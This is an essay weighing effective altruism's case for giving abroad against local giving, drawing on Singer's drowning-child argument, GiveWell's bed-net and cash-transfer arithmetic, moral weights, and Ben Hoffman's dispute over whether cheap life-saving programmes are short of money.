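# Effective altruism's global priorities and the case for local giving

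## What effective altruism asks of donors, and what local giving is

Effective altruism is the project of finding the ways to help others that do the most good, and acting on them. The name also refers to the movement that has grown around this project since about 2007, which includes charity evaluators, grantmakers, careers advisers and more than eleven thousand people who have pledged a tenth of their income. Local giving means giving money or time to people and institutions in one's own community. A dollar usually buys far more health in a very poor country than in a rich one, so a donor who follows the movement's reasoning will seldom find the best use of money close to home.

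Carol Sue Snowden gave close to home. She worked for thirty years at the Whitehall branch of the public library in Columbus, Ohio, drove a used Chevrolet and spent little except on books. When she died in 2008, aged 57, she left more than $1 million to the library and to local schools. The news drew a gasp from her colleagues, HuffPost reported, and $530,000 of the money went to her own branch. (The Columbus Metropolitan Library, in its own account, has the whole million going to the library.)

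An effective altruist can admire Snowden for saving the money but regret where she gave it. By the movement's estimates, charities in poor countries can prevent a death for a few thousand dollars, and her money went to institutions in one of the richest countries in the world. In her defence, she knew the branch and its readers better than a distant donor could, and she may have felt she owed something to the place where she had spent her working life.

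### Singer's argument

The case against Snowden's choice goes back to Peter Singer's (1972) philosophy article about a refugee crisis, *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. Nine million people had fled poverty, a cyclone and civil war in East Bengal, and keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, or about £52 each. When Singer wrote, donors and governments had given about £65 million. Britain, one of the more generous countries, had given £14.75 million, while its share of the cost of developing the Concorde airliner was more than £275 million.

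A later *Study Guide* to the article separates four premises, which in plain words run as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. People in affluent countries can prevent some of it by giving to relief organisations.
3. They can do this without giving up anything nearly as important, since much of their money goes on things like clothes they do not need for warmth.
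4. Anyone who can prevent something bad at no comparable moral cost ought to do so.

It follows that affluent people ought to give. Singer meant that giving is a duty, and that a person who buys the clothes instead does wrong rather than just passing up a chance to be generous.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Singer supports with a now-famous case. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a child's death. Singer also offered a weaker version, which requires people to prevent very bad things only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thought even that version would transform the lives of people in rich countries. The stronger one might require a donor to keep giving until another pound would cause as much suffering at home as it relieved in Bengal.

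Singer drew two consequences from the principle. One is that distance does not matter in itself, so a neighbour's child ten yards away has no greater claim to help than a stranger ten thousand miles away. Singer allowed that people may judge nearby needs better and meet them more reliably, which would be a reason to help neighbours first, but he thought that fast communication and expert relief workers had largely removed that advantage. Evidence about how well aid works could overturn this view. A critic can also agree that distance is irrelevant and still hold that people have special duties, which are owed to particular people, such as family, neighbours or fellow citizens, because of one's relation to them.

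The other consequence is that the number of people who could help does not reduce what each of them owes. Singer considered a donor who reasons that nobody needs to give more than £5, because the refugees would have enough if everyone in similar circumstances gave that much. This would be right if everyone did give £5, but they do not, so a larger gift prevents suffering that would otherwise continue. What a person ought to give therefore depends on what others actually give, and a later donor owes less if others have already given enough.

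### From the article to the organisations

Singer's influence on the movement was large but uneven. *Our Story*, the charity evaluator GiveWell's account of its beginnings, does not mention him. Eight friends working in finance wanted to know where to donate, found little public information on whether charities' work succeeded, and were refused when they asked private foundations to share what they had learned. In 2007 two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs and raised $300,000 from former coworkers to pursue the question full time. They wanted to know which gift did the most good, whereas Singer had asked whether people should give. The difference affects where donors send their money. MacAskill, a founder of the movement, later argued that donors should generally not respond to high-profile disasters, a category that includes the one in East Bengal, because other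 programmes tend to do more good for the same money.

Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits Singer's article with inspiring two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, who launched the organisation in 2009 with Ord's wife, Bernadette Young. Its members promise at least 10 percent of their income. The early pledge directed the money to fighting poverty in developing countries, but the current one refers to improving the lives of others, which can include animals and people not yet born. The organisation has 11,207 members, who have donated over $500 million, according to its *We’re a global community giving part of our income*. MacAskill and Ben Todd added a careers service, 80,000 Hours, in 2011. In February 2012 Ord, MacAskill and two colleagues set up the Centre for Effective Altruism, which gave the movement its name.

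Its largest donors came to it partly through Singer. In *Guest post from Cari Tuna* (2011), Cari Tuna recalled reading about GiveWell in Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* while preparing to leave journalism for philanthropy. She and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had just created a foundation, Good Ventures. People advised her to consider the couple's passions, but she said in the newspaper profile *Facebook Fortune* that this was "not exactly the approach I was trying to take". She wanted to know which causes were best, whereas Snowden seems to have started from what she loved.

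GiveWell began looking into riskier and less proven projects in 2011, under the name GiveWell Labs, and Good Ventures joined it as a partner. In 2014 they renamed the venture the Open Philanthropy Project, partly because it was becoming very different from a search for evidence-backed charities serving the global poor (Open Philanthropy, 2014). It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion to causes including malaria vaccines, farm animals and American housing policy. Since 2015 the causes have also included AI safety, work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them. The two organisations remain close, and Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on Coefficient Giving's, according to GiveWell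 (2017, updated December 2025).

Some critics doubt that the movement was ever mainly about poverty. For *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Mollie Gleiberman (2023) read thousands of documents from the movement's forums and organisations. She concluded that the movement emphasised poverty in public, while its core members cared most about AI and other threats to humanity's survival. She shows convincingly that those concerns are as old as the movement. Ord already worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied such threats, when he conceived Giving What We Can. Her claim that poverty served chiefly to bring in recruits is less convincing, because 48 percent of pledged donations in 2025 went to global health and wellbeing and 14 percent to reducing catastrophic risks. GiveWell alone directed $427 million to programmes in 32 countries in its latest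 reporting year (GiveWell, 2026).

Effective altruism asks less of an ordinary donor than Singer did. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023) defends it as one worthwhile project among the several a person may have. On this view, nobody has to put every spare dollar into it, and a donor who picks a good cause over a better one still deserves praise, though less. Chappell also allows for special duties, so someone might first meet limited obligations near home and then give wherever the money does the most good. He himself leans toward the less accommodating view that helping people more is always better. A donor like Snowden could accept the conciliatory version and still wonder whether giving a life's savings locally goes beyond those limited obligations.

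### How effective altruists compare gifts

Impartiality means counting equal benefits equally, whoever receives them and wherever they live. Saving a child in Malawi from malaria counts for as much as saving a child in Ohio from an equally dangerous disease. Impartiality favours giving abroad only because saving a life costs less there. If it cost least in Columbus, an impartial donor would give in Columbus.

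The price that matters is the marginal cost, the cost of the next unit of good (such as the next death averted), rather than the average cost. In 2025, for example, GiveWell considered grants expected to do at least 8 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, while its grants averaged 16 times, so a dollar spent at that minimum did about half as much good as the average dollar. A programme's funding gap is the amount of additional money it could use at roughly its advertised cost-effectiveness. The size of these gaps is disputed, and the writer Ben Hoffman has argued that the advertised prices are inconsistent with the supposed shortage of money.

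A gift's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with the gift and what would have happened without it. If another donor is ready to buy the same bed nets, paying for them mostly frees that donor's money for something else. The £5 argument goes wrong here because it assumes gifts that nobody will make.

Some goods take years to appear, so funders aim at an intermediate goal, something they seek as a means to later good. Coefficient Giving, for instance, wants less lead in people's blood but often judges its grants by whether they reduce lead in spices and paint. Funds, recruits and influence are intermediate goals too. Chappell lists building the movement, to bring more resources to its other causes, among effective altruism's four main areas of work. Lead in turmeric directly causes lead in blood, but the path from a new recruit to a life saved is longer and harder to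 check. Pursuing recruits or influence may also affect non-members, meaning people who are affected by a movement's choices but neither belong to it nor agreed to its priorities.

### Three kinds of help close to home

Local giving is defined by where a gift goes, whatever the donor's reason. Snowden's bequest qualifies, and so does an afternoon at a food pantry or a cheque to the high school band. How far "one's own community" extends is debatable. Giving What We Can's *Should charity begin at home?* (2022) points out that it could mean the town, the country or humankind, and treats any choice among them as somewhat arbitrary. That is a fair objection to a rigid boundary, though people do share roads, schools and libraries, which are in definite places. The article accepts both kinds of giving, and suggests that a donor might volunteer nearby and send money abroad.

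Philanthrolocalism is the doctrine that giving should go first to one's own place and its people. Jeremy Beer set it out in 2013 in a manifesto for a meeting of Front Porch Republic, a localist group. William Schambra quoted the manifesto the following year in *The Coming Showdown Between Philanthrolocalism and Effective Altruism*, and Mark Mitchell (2014) shared Schambra's article with the group's readers that May in *Philanthrolocalism vs. Effective Altruism*. Beer's definition extends well beyond the needs of the poor to include neighbours, churches, businesses, cultural institutions, civic associations and the local ecology. He holds that people have duties to what is nearest that they never chose and that come with "birth and propinquity", as MercatorNet quotes him. Schambra adds a political argument from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of early American democracy, that people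 learn to govern themselves by settling small matters with neighbours they may not like.

Mutual aid is help that members of a community exchange as equals, rather than gifts from donors to recipients. For example, neighbours may mind one another's children, with this week's helper needing help the next. Mutual aid need not be local, since members of a burial society can pay for one another's funerals even if they live across a country. Most local giving is not mutual, since a library's readers do not repay the donor who left it a bequest. But the two can overlap. In Schambra's account of Tocqueville, Americans said they stopped to help a stranded traveller because they hoped someone would do the same for them.

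A donor can therefore give locally without believing that anyone ought to. A philanthrolocalist believes that donors ought to give locally, and so disagrees with effective altruists about principle as well as about how to use a particular million dollars.

### Where American donations go

Americans give more like Snowden than like Tuna, judging by the size of their gifts. Total giving reached $617.20 billion in 2025, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026), an annual estimate by researchers at Indiana University.

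| Recipients, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Religion | 151.58 |
| Human services | 99.50 |
| Education | 92.01 |
| Foundations | 79.05 |
| Public-society benefit | 72.06 |
| Health | 61.43 |
| International affairs | 33.02 |
| Arts, culture and humanities | 27.31 |
| Environment and animals | 24.57 |

International affairs received about 5 percent of the total, not much more than the arts. The category is an imperfect measure of giving abroad. Devex's *Could US charitable giving eclipse the government as a source of aid?* (2025) notes that it covers American nonprofits that describe themselves as working in international affairs. ECFA's *Study Finds Giving Exceeded $600 Billion in 2025* reports that missionary societies are counted under religion. The other categories aren't entirely local either, since a gift to a university may cross the country. Foundations do seem to give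 near home. Schambra quotes Eric Friedman, a critic of the habit, who wrote that donors had restricted 90 percent of American foundations to particular regions. Even if the true international share were twice the published one, about 90 percent of giving would stay in the United States.

Effective altruists see these figures as a sign of much good left undone, while philanthrolocalists see a healthy attachment to place. This difference rests on whether loyalty to a library branch, or the habits of citizenship that local institutions teach, should be weighed alongside illness and death. The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden when a movement ranks the whole world's needs and gathers money and influence to act on the ranking, because many of the people affected don't belong to the movement. They disagree, too, about whether local efforts add up. The hope that everyone would be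 cared for if every community cared for its own depends, like the £5 argument, on others doing their part. The poorest places have few donors like the Columbus librarian who had a million dollars to leave. Some needs are also for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid, so no single town has much reason to pay for them.

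## The arithmetic for giving abroad

The simplest argument for giving abroad is that the same sum matters more to someone with a lower income. An extra hundred dollars changes little for a surgeon in Ohio, but it is more than a month's earnings for a farm labourer who makes $900 a year. Economists often model this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, whether from $900 to $1,800 a year or from $45,000 to $90,000.

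### What an extra dollar is worth

Suppose a person's well-being is u(y) = k ln y, where y is yearly income and k is a constant, the same for everyone. The worth of one more dollar is the slope of this curve:

u′(y) = k / y

If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar adds k/900 to the well-being of a labourer who earns $900 and k/45,000 to that of someone who earns $45,000, where k is a constant. The dollar therefore does 50 times as much good for the labourer. Lower prices in poor countries do not change this ratio. If prices are half as high where she lives, the extra dollar buys twice as much, but so does the rest of her income, so each additional purchase adds half as much to her well-being.

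Giving abroad has a smaller advantage for larger gifts, because the recipient grows richer as the money arrives. A gift of $1,000 raises the labourer's log income by ln(1,900/900), or about 0.75, and that of someone with $45,000 by ln(46,000/45,000), or about 0.022. The ratio is 34 rather than 50.

The logarithm is only one possible curve. If the worth of a dollar falls more slowly, in proportion to the square root of income, the ratio drops from 50 to about 7. If it falls in proportion to income raised to the power 1.5, the ratio exceeds 350. The figure of 50 therefore depends on the curve chosen, but any curve that flattens as income rises favours the poorer recipient. The rule also assumes that the whole dollar reaches the recipient and that the same proportional rise in income is worth the same to everyone.

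### From a bed net to a life saved

GiveWell estimates that some programmes in poor countries do more good per dollar than giving cash. It uses cash transfers as its benchmark and looks for programmes that do several times as much good for the same money. One of its top charities, the Against Malaria Foundation, buys insecticide-treated bed nets that kill or repel mosquitoes. In December 2024 GiveWell recommended a $96 million grant for about 35 million nets in Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Zambia. GiveWell's analysis, *Against Malaria Foundation*, works through the arithmetic for the Nigerian part of the grant, starting with a hypothetical $1 million.

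A net costs less than $5 to buy and deliver. Reaching one child under five costs $20.20, however, because older people use many of the nets and some nets go unused. The $1 million therefore reaches about 49,500 young children. GiveWell estimates that 22 percent of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves about 38,500 who gain protection. The nets wear out, so the protection lasts 1.2 years on average. Without it, malaria would kill 0.68 percent of these children each year, and the nets prevent 55 percent of those deaths:

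38,500 × 1.2 × 0.0068 × 0.55 ≈ 170 deaths averted

That comes to about $5,875 for each young child saved. Each net is cheap, but saving a life costs far more because, even without a net, malaria would kill fewer than 1 in 100 of these children in a year.

To compare deaths with income, GiveWell uses moral weights, which are numbers for how much different outcomes matter. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1, and averting the death of a child under five from malaria counts as 116. On these weights the young children's lives alone make the nets 6 times as good as cash. Adding the deaths averted among older people, and the higher wages that protected children may earn as adults, doubles this to 12. GiveWell then adds 53 percent for other benefits and drawbacks, takes off 4 percent for doubts about the charity's performance, and takes off 15 percent because other funders might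 have paid for some of the nets:

12 × 1.53 × 0.96 × 0.85 ≈ 15

The nets therefore come out at about 15 times the benchmark, and the cost per life saved is about $4,300 once people of all ages are counted. GiveWell (2024) put the usual average for its top charities at $3,000 to $5,500 per life saved.

GiveWell also publishes a range for most of these inputs, and thinks each true value is about as likely to fall inside its range as outside it.

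| Input for Nigeria | Best guess | Range | Multiple of cash across the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per young child reached | $20.20 | $15.15 to $25.25 | 20 to 12 |
| Children who would have had a net anyway | 22% | 14% to 30% | 16 to 14 |
| Years of protection | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 10 to 19 |
| Young children malaria would kill each year | 0.68% | 0.34% to 1.02% | 7 to 22 |
| Share of those deaths that nets prevent | 55% | 44% to 66% | 12 to 18 |

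The death rate is the input that matters most and the one that worries GiveWell most. GiveWell's sources disagree about how many children malaria kills, for reasons its staff do not fully understand. If the death rate and the years of protection were both at the bottom of their ranges, the nets would be about 5 times as good as cash, below the minimum of 8 times that GiveWell required at the time.

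The counterfactual is also more complicated than a child having no net. Without the grant, an American government programme would have kept distributing nets in the Nigerian states concerned, but less often. GiveWell expects its grant to shorten the wait between campaigns from roughly 48–55 months to 40. It made that estimate before the United States cut its malaria funding in 2025, and it had not followed up most of its earlier grants to the charity in depth.

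GiveWell did more checking before its largest grant so far, $276 million in 2026 for nets across the Congo. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the money will pay for about 92 million nets, half of which nobody would otherwise have distributed, and will avert about 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death averted. GiveWell used a national household survey to compare children born just before a net campaign with those born just after it. According to its *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, mortality was 16 percent lower among young children born in the year after a campaign, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3. This result is consistent with GiveWell's model but doesn't confirm it, and the evidence that nets save lives still comes mainly from trials in other places,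 which GiveWell adjusts for local conditions.

### The same gift in Kenya and the United States

Randomised experiments have given cash to poor people in both rich and poor countries, which allows a rough test of the income rule. In the largest Kenyan experiment, in Siaya County, the charity GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 households with thatched roofs, in three payments over eight months. The sum equalled about 75 percent of a year's household spending. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, randomised which of 653 villages received the money. They also varied the share of villages that received it, two thirds in some areas and one third in others, to measure the effects on neighbours.

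About eighteen months after the transfers began, recipients were spending 13 percent more than similar households in control villages. Households that had received nothing were also spending 13 percent more, largely because they earned more in wages. Each dollar sent to the area raised local economic activity by about $2.50, while prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average. The economists suspect that the area had spare capacity, since the typical shop or mill had one worker, who could serve more customers without hiring anyone.

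The multiplier of 2.5 is less certain than the gains in spending, because the household surveys mostly missed the first months after the payments, when people spent fastest. One of the economists, Paul Niehaus, also co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board. This could bias the result, though the random assignment protects against much of that bias.

*Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) uses records of more than 100,000 births, collected in the same villages in 2023. In the years of the transfers, infant mortality among recipients was 19.5 deaths per thousand births below the control rate of about 40, a reduction of 48 percent. Deaths before age five fell by 45 percent. The gains were largest for babies whose families were receiving money in the month of birth. Families that received it before a pregnancy began saw essentially no benefit, and the effect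 disappeared once the payments ended. Recipients gave birth in hospital more often. In the three months before and after a birth, women also worked about 24 fewer hours a week, a cut of roughly half, which the economists think helped the babies survive.

The mortality finding was the one the researchers had committed in advance to testing, and death rates in the two groups of villages had been similar before the transfers. The evidence on timing is weaker. Using the method they had originally registered, the researchers estimated that cash raised deaths at every stage of pregnancy, but they judged that method biased and replaced it. Families also had to recall births and deaths from up to twelve years earlier.

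The programme was an expensive way to save lives. Walker and colleagues estimate that it averted about 86 child deaths, at more than $120,000 in transfers for each. Giving only to women in the last three months of pregnancy might reduce this to about $39,000, which is still nine times the cost of saving a life with nets in Nigeria. But cash also helps families in other ways, and most of its benefit in Kenya came from higher spending.

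The American experiment gave each person far more money. The research organisation OpenResearch enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with household incomes up to three times the federal poverty line. A lottery gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month as a control group. The larger payments equalled about 40 percent of the average household income of $29,900. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours less a week and earned about $1,800 less a year than the control group. They spent most of the money on everyday goods and services and used most of the extra time for leisure. The quality of their jobs did not improve, and they reported higher well-being in the first year but not afterwards.

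*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and food security, but these also soon faded. Recipients used more hospital and dental care, but neither their physical health nor that of the children in their households improved.

Another American trial, Baby's First Years, gave cash to families at the stage of life when it had helped most in Kenya. Starting in 2018 and 2019, low-income new mothers in four cities received either $333 or $20 a month for 72 months. According to Vivalt and colleagues, the trial's evaluators found no effect on whether the mothers worked. This is evidence against the worry that cash discourages work, at least for this smaller sum, but it shows little about how much good the money did.

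Under the income rule, treating each household as one person, a Kenyan household's 75 percent boost for one year is worth ln 1.75, or 0.56. An American household's 40 percent boost for three years is worth 3 × ln 1.4, or 1.01. The American household should therefore have gained nearly twice as much, but helping it cost $36,000, 36 times the cost of helping the Kenyan one. The predicted gain per dollar is about 20 times larger in Kenya, before counting the neighbours' gains or the infants who survived.

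The trials cannot confirm the figure of 20, because they measured different things. Fewer than six in every thousand American babies die in their first year, so no trial of this size could have detected an effect on infant deaths. The American recipients were also scattered across nineteen counties, so any benefit to their neighbours would have been too spread out to detect. In Texas and Illinois, working less appears mainly as lost earnings, whereas in Siaya it may have kept babies alive. Rest also has some value in both places that neither earnings nor health statistics capture well.

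I would still be surprised if better measurement reversed the order.

The gap is twentyfold, so the estimates could be off by a lot without changing the result. But the trials show only that cash goes further in Siaya. A donor in Columbus could instead fund a well-chosen local project, which might do much more good than handing out $1,000 a month.

### How much a life weighs against income

The comparison between nets and cash depends on the moral weights. GiveWell (2025) calls its present approach to them unsatisfactory and describes it as a collection of ad hoc projects and adjustments. The weight is 84 for a newborn's life, 134 for a five-year-old's, 86 for a forty-year-old's and 12 for that of someone over eighty.

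In early 2019 these numbers came from GiveWell's staff, who valued a child's life at 48 and an adult's at 85. GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask poor people for their own valuations. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes a survey of 1,820 people in Ghana and Kenya, who put a higher value on preventing deaths, especially those of young children, than the staff had. GiveWell raised both values to 100, and later used a survey of about 70 large donors to vary them by age.

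Asking the people affected is better than asking the staff, but the answers are hard to turn into a number. In IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, many respondents would not put a price on life, and a substantial share chose to save one more life no matter how many families could have received cash instead. Taken literally, that choice gives a life infinite weight. But these respondents may have found the question offensive, or they might choose differently with real money.

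People's actual spending, however, suggests a much lower value of life than GiveWell uses. Economists can infer the value people put on survival from what they pay to reduce a small risk of death. Walker and colleagues report that most such studies among people this poor imply less than $5,000 per life, while GiveWell's weights imply about $88,000 in the Kenyan setting. The choice of figure matters because they calculate that cash for pregnant women is a better programme than malaria medicine only if a life is valued at less than about $11,500.

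Using the lower figures respects the priorities of the people donors want to help. But a mother who lives on $900 a year cannot pay much for anything, so a low payment may show how poor she is rather than how little she values her child's life. Walker and colleagues partly accept this. They would use the low values to choose between cash and health care for the same people, but not to argue that poor people should get less health care.

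Some critics would replace the weights. The Happier Lives Institute proposes measuring every outcome by its effect on how people rate their own lives. Its *Estimating moral weights* (2020) applies this method to both doubled consumption and a young child's death. In 2023, GiveWell used a version of the method to assess StrongMinds, a charity that provides psychotherapy. It concluded that StrongMinds was less cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities, but it thinks the method deserves more study.

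The weights matter more for some comparisons between programmes than for others. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* estimates very roughly that $10,000 can double the consumption of 15 people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two deaths from malaria. GiveWell gives 30 points for averting a lifetime of clubfoot, so the three options score 15, 240 and 232. A small change in the weights would put malaria ahead of clubfoot, but cash would catch up only if its weight were about fifteen times higher, or about six times higher if the Kenyan multiplier of 2.5 applied everywhere.

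The estimate for nets in Nigeria is similarly robust. Using the staff's old weight of 48 for a child instead of 116, with everything else unchanged, lowers it from 15 times the benchmark to about 11. The dispute also adds little to the case for giving in rich countries. A donor who gives more weight to income has a reason to move money from nets in Nigeria to cash in Kenya, but under the income rule both rank far above cash in Ohio.

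Chappell replies to people who distrust such calculations that numbers should inform judgment, not replace it. This seems right for close calls such as clubfoot against malaria, where a donor's view of pain or independence can reasonably decide. When the gap is wide, a donor needs a stronger reason to go against the numbers. At $4,300 a life, Snowden's $1 million would save about 230 people, provided the programme could absorb the money at that price and did no harm that GiveWell has missed. If GiveWell is too optimistic by a factor of three, the figure is still more than 70. Someone who still prefers the library needs a reason that isn't counted in those figures, such as a debt to the town where she worked.

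## The dispute over whether cheap ways to save lives are short of money

In *A drowning child is hard to find* (2019), Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, asks why, if $4,300 saves a life, people with billions of dollars who have seen the same estimates leave so many lives unsaved. He thinks that much less money can be spent at the advertised prices than donors suppose. He concludes that people of ordinary means should look after themselves and those around them instead.

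### Ten million deaths at $5,000 each

Hoffman starts with the about 10 million people a year who died of communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional causes, according to the 2017 Global Burden of Disease study. These are roughly the deaths that GiveWell's top charities try to prevent. He then assumes, generously, that $5,000 would prevent any one of them.

| Deaths prevented in a year | Number | Cost at $5,000 each |
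| --- | --- | --- |
| All four causes | 10 million | $50 billion |
| A tenth of those | 1 million | $5 billion |
| All malaria deaths | 619,800 | $3.1 billion |
| Half of malaria deaths | 309,900 | $1.55 billion |
| A tenth of malaria deaths | 61,980 | $310 million |

The Gates Foundation had an endowment of about $50 billion, so on these figures it could pay to halve malaria deaths almost indefinitely. Hoffman doubts that anyone could prevent all 10 million deaths for $5,000 each, but this strengthens his case, because the fewer lives money can save at that price, the smaller the funding gap. If more spending could cut malaria deaths by only a tenth, Good Ventures could cover the $310 million a year by itself.

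If the shortfall is large, Hoffman says, a foundation could pay to end malaria deaths in one country for one year. The drop in deaths would show up in the statistics and reveal the cost of saving a life much more precisely than any model. He expects that cost to be well above or well below $5,000, because GiveWell marks its estimates down for weak evidence. If nets work as well as the trials suggest, they should cost less per life saved than GiveWell estimates. A test of deworming pills would be even more valuable, since most of their expected benefit comes from a 1 to 2 percent chance that they do enormous good.

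No foundation had run such an experiment. Hoffman infers that the big foundations either are "hoarding money at the price of millions of preventable deaths" or know that the opportunity is smaller than donors are told. He argues that a small donor who trusts these foundations should give to them, and that a donor who doesn't trust them has no reason to believe the figures that they and their advisers promote. He calls the figures marketing meant to control donors' behaviour. He advises people to spend money on themselves, their friends and their communities, and to try specific things that might have specific benefits.

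### A yearly bill and a fortune

Alexander Gordon-Brown, commenting on the post, objected that Hoffman had compared a yearly cost with a stock of wealth. Preventing deaths at the same rate would cost $500 billion over a decade, far more than any foundation could pay, and about $4 billion over a month, which would look easily affordable. The Gates Foundation was giving away a few billion dollars a year, and Good Ventures about a tenth as much. To cover Hoffman's highest cost estimate, the Gates Foundation would have had to spend everything it owned in about a year.

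That might be worth doing if one year were enough. Hoffman thinks that pushing infections close to zero, even briefly, would bring lasting gains. Other commenters replied that nets wear out, that people with HIV need drugs every year, and that measles cases rose by 30 percent in 2017 after gaps in vaccination. Hoffman answered that a rise from a very low level does not bring cases back to the old level. This is a fair point about measles, but it does little to answer the objection about nets, which GiveWell expects to protect a Nigerian child for 1.2 years on average.

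Gordon-Brown's objection refutes the $50 billion version of the argument but not the malaria version, because a foundation with several billion dollars can pay $310 million a year for a long time.

Another objection concerns the price of saving a life. Jeff Kaufman defended giving to the global poor in *There's Lots More To Do* (2019), and he addressed the price in the discussion below the Effective Altruism Forum's copy. He imagined giving the Against Malaria Foundation $2.3 billion, or $5,000 for each of about 450,000 malaria deaths a year. The charity could not prevent them all, since it would struggle to grow so fast and nets don't stop every death. But its failure would be weak evidence of what saving the next life costs, because that can be $5,000 even if preventing the last deaths costs a hundred times as much.

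Hoffman accepts that costs rise and says this is his point. His definition of the funding gap excludes deaths that cost much more than the advertised price to prevent. Gordon-Brown meant the cost of ending the diseases, which is higher when some deaths are expensive to prevent. Apart from this difference in definition, they disagree mostly about how quickly the price rises. In February 2026 another commenter, Myron Hedderson, defended GiveWell but agreed that the gap in Hoffman's sense was not large. He thought a typical charity could use between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of dollars more in a year.

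### Why GiveWell told Good Ventures to leave gaps open

Hoffman's best evidence came from GiveWell's own advice. In 2015 its top charities could have used more than $100 million from Good Ventures, but GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) recommended $44.4 million.

GiveWell was worried about other donors. If Good Ventures paid for everything, GiveWell would stop recommending the charities to individuals, who were about to give them tens of millions of dollars that year and might give far more later. It considered three policies:

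- Good Ventures could wait for individuals to give in December, then fill whatever gap remained. The charities would get all the money they needed, but an individual's gift would only save Good Ventures money. GiveWell called this "funging".
- Good Ventures could match individuals' gifts dollar for dollar. This would encourage individuals, but their choices would then fix how much the foundation gave and to whom.
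- Good Ventures could pay a set share and leave the rest to others, whatever they did. GiveWell called this "splitting", and chose it.

GiveWell wanted Good Ventures to cover all of the most important gaps, which came to $24.9 million, and half of the $88.8 million in gaps that it considered good options for individuals. It recommended the larger of the two sums:

max(24.9, 0.5 × 88.8) = 44.4

Hoffman replies in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that half was far too little for a foundation planning to give away around ten billion dollars. He puts its fair share above 80 percent and sees no reason for it to bargain with small donors who had not tried to exploit it. He also thinks that splitting gave donors a false impression, because they saw a huge foundation backing these charities, heard that money was short, and naturally assumed that the foundation could not afford the rest.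 In a later comment on his 2019 post, he recalled putting this more harshly at the time, saying that Good Ventures kept it true that $3,500 would save a child's life by holding back, and that more children died of malaria as a result.

In Wei Dai's *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, Holden Karnofsky answers that GiveWell expected individual giving to grow, but to grow less if Good Ventures always filled funding gaps completely. The economist S. Nageeb Ali told Open Philanthropy (2016) that splitting, in which a foundation pays only part of a gap, was uncommon but defensible because it required no negotiation with thousands of people. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that splitting does not fully protect a small donor's influence, because an unfilled gap may carry over to the next year. In that case, a small donor's dollar shrinks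 next year's gap by a dollar, and a foundation that pays half of each gap then gives 50 cents less.

Karnofsky was right that other donors would give more. GiveWell raised $415 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) puts the foundation's commitment over the three years that included 2024 at $300 million, or an average of $100 million a year, so perhaps three quarters of the 2024 money came from elsewhere. This is weak evidence for splitting, which GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped after one year.

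In 2016 Karnofsky gave another reason for limiting gifts to the top charities. He guessed that the last dollar Open Philanthropy ever gave would do more good than a dollar given to those charities now, and Open Philanthropy advised Good Ventures to cap its gifts to them at $50 million. Hoffman objects that an organisation so confident in its later projects shouldn't fund the top charities at all, and that if its returns instead fall as it spends more, it should give money to smaller donors with good judgment.

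Hoffman's dilemma therefore leaves out some possibilities. A foundation can believe the $5,000 figure and still save for later or divide its money among causes, and Kaufman adds that it may not want to supply most of a charity's income. Good Ventures did all of this openly, since GiveWell published the reasoning on its blog. Still, Hoffman was right that some of these cheap ways to save lives lacked money in 2015 because a couple who could easily have paid had decided, on GiveWell's advice, to leave some of the funding to other donors, and most donors probably didn't realize this.

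### How the price has moved as spending grew

Good Ventures has since become much less cautious. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, about as much as in the previous decade. In November it added $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The new total is $4.5 billion over three years, an annual rate more than thirty times that of 2015. Good Ventures would be unlikely to commit this much if it privately disbelieved GiveWell's figures.

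It is harder to say whether they should have done it sooner. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the surge mainly to an expectation that Good Ventures and others will give much more as volatile assets rise in value. If so, saving a life costs less now than it will after the new money arrives. Nobody could have relied on those assets in 2015. But $44 million was less than half a percent of what Good Ventures planned to give away, and filling the rest of that year's gap would hardly have affected its later plans.

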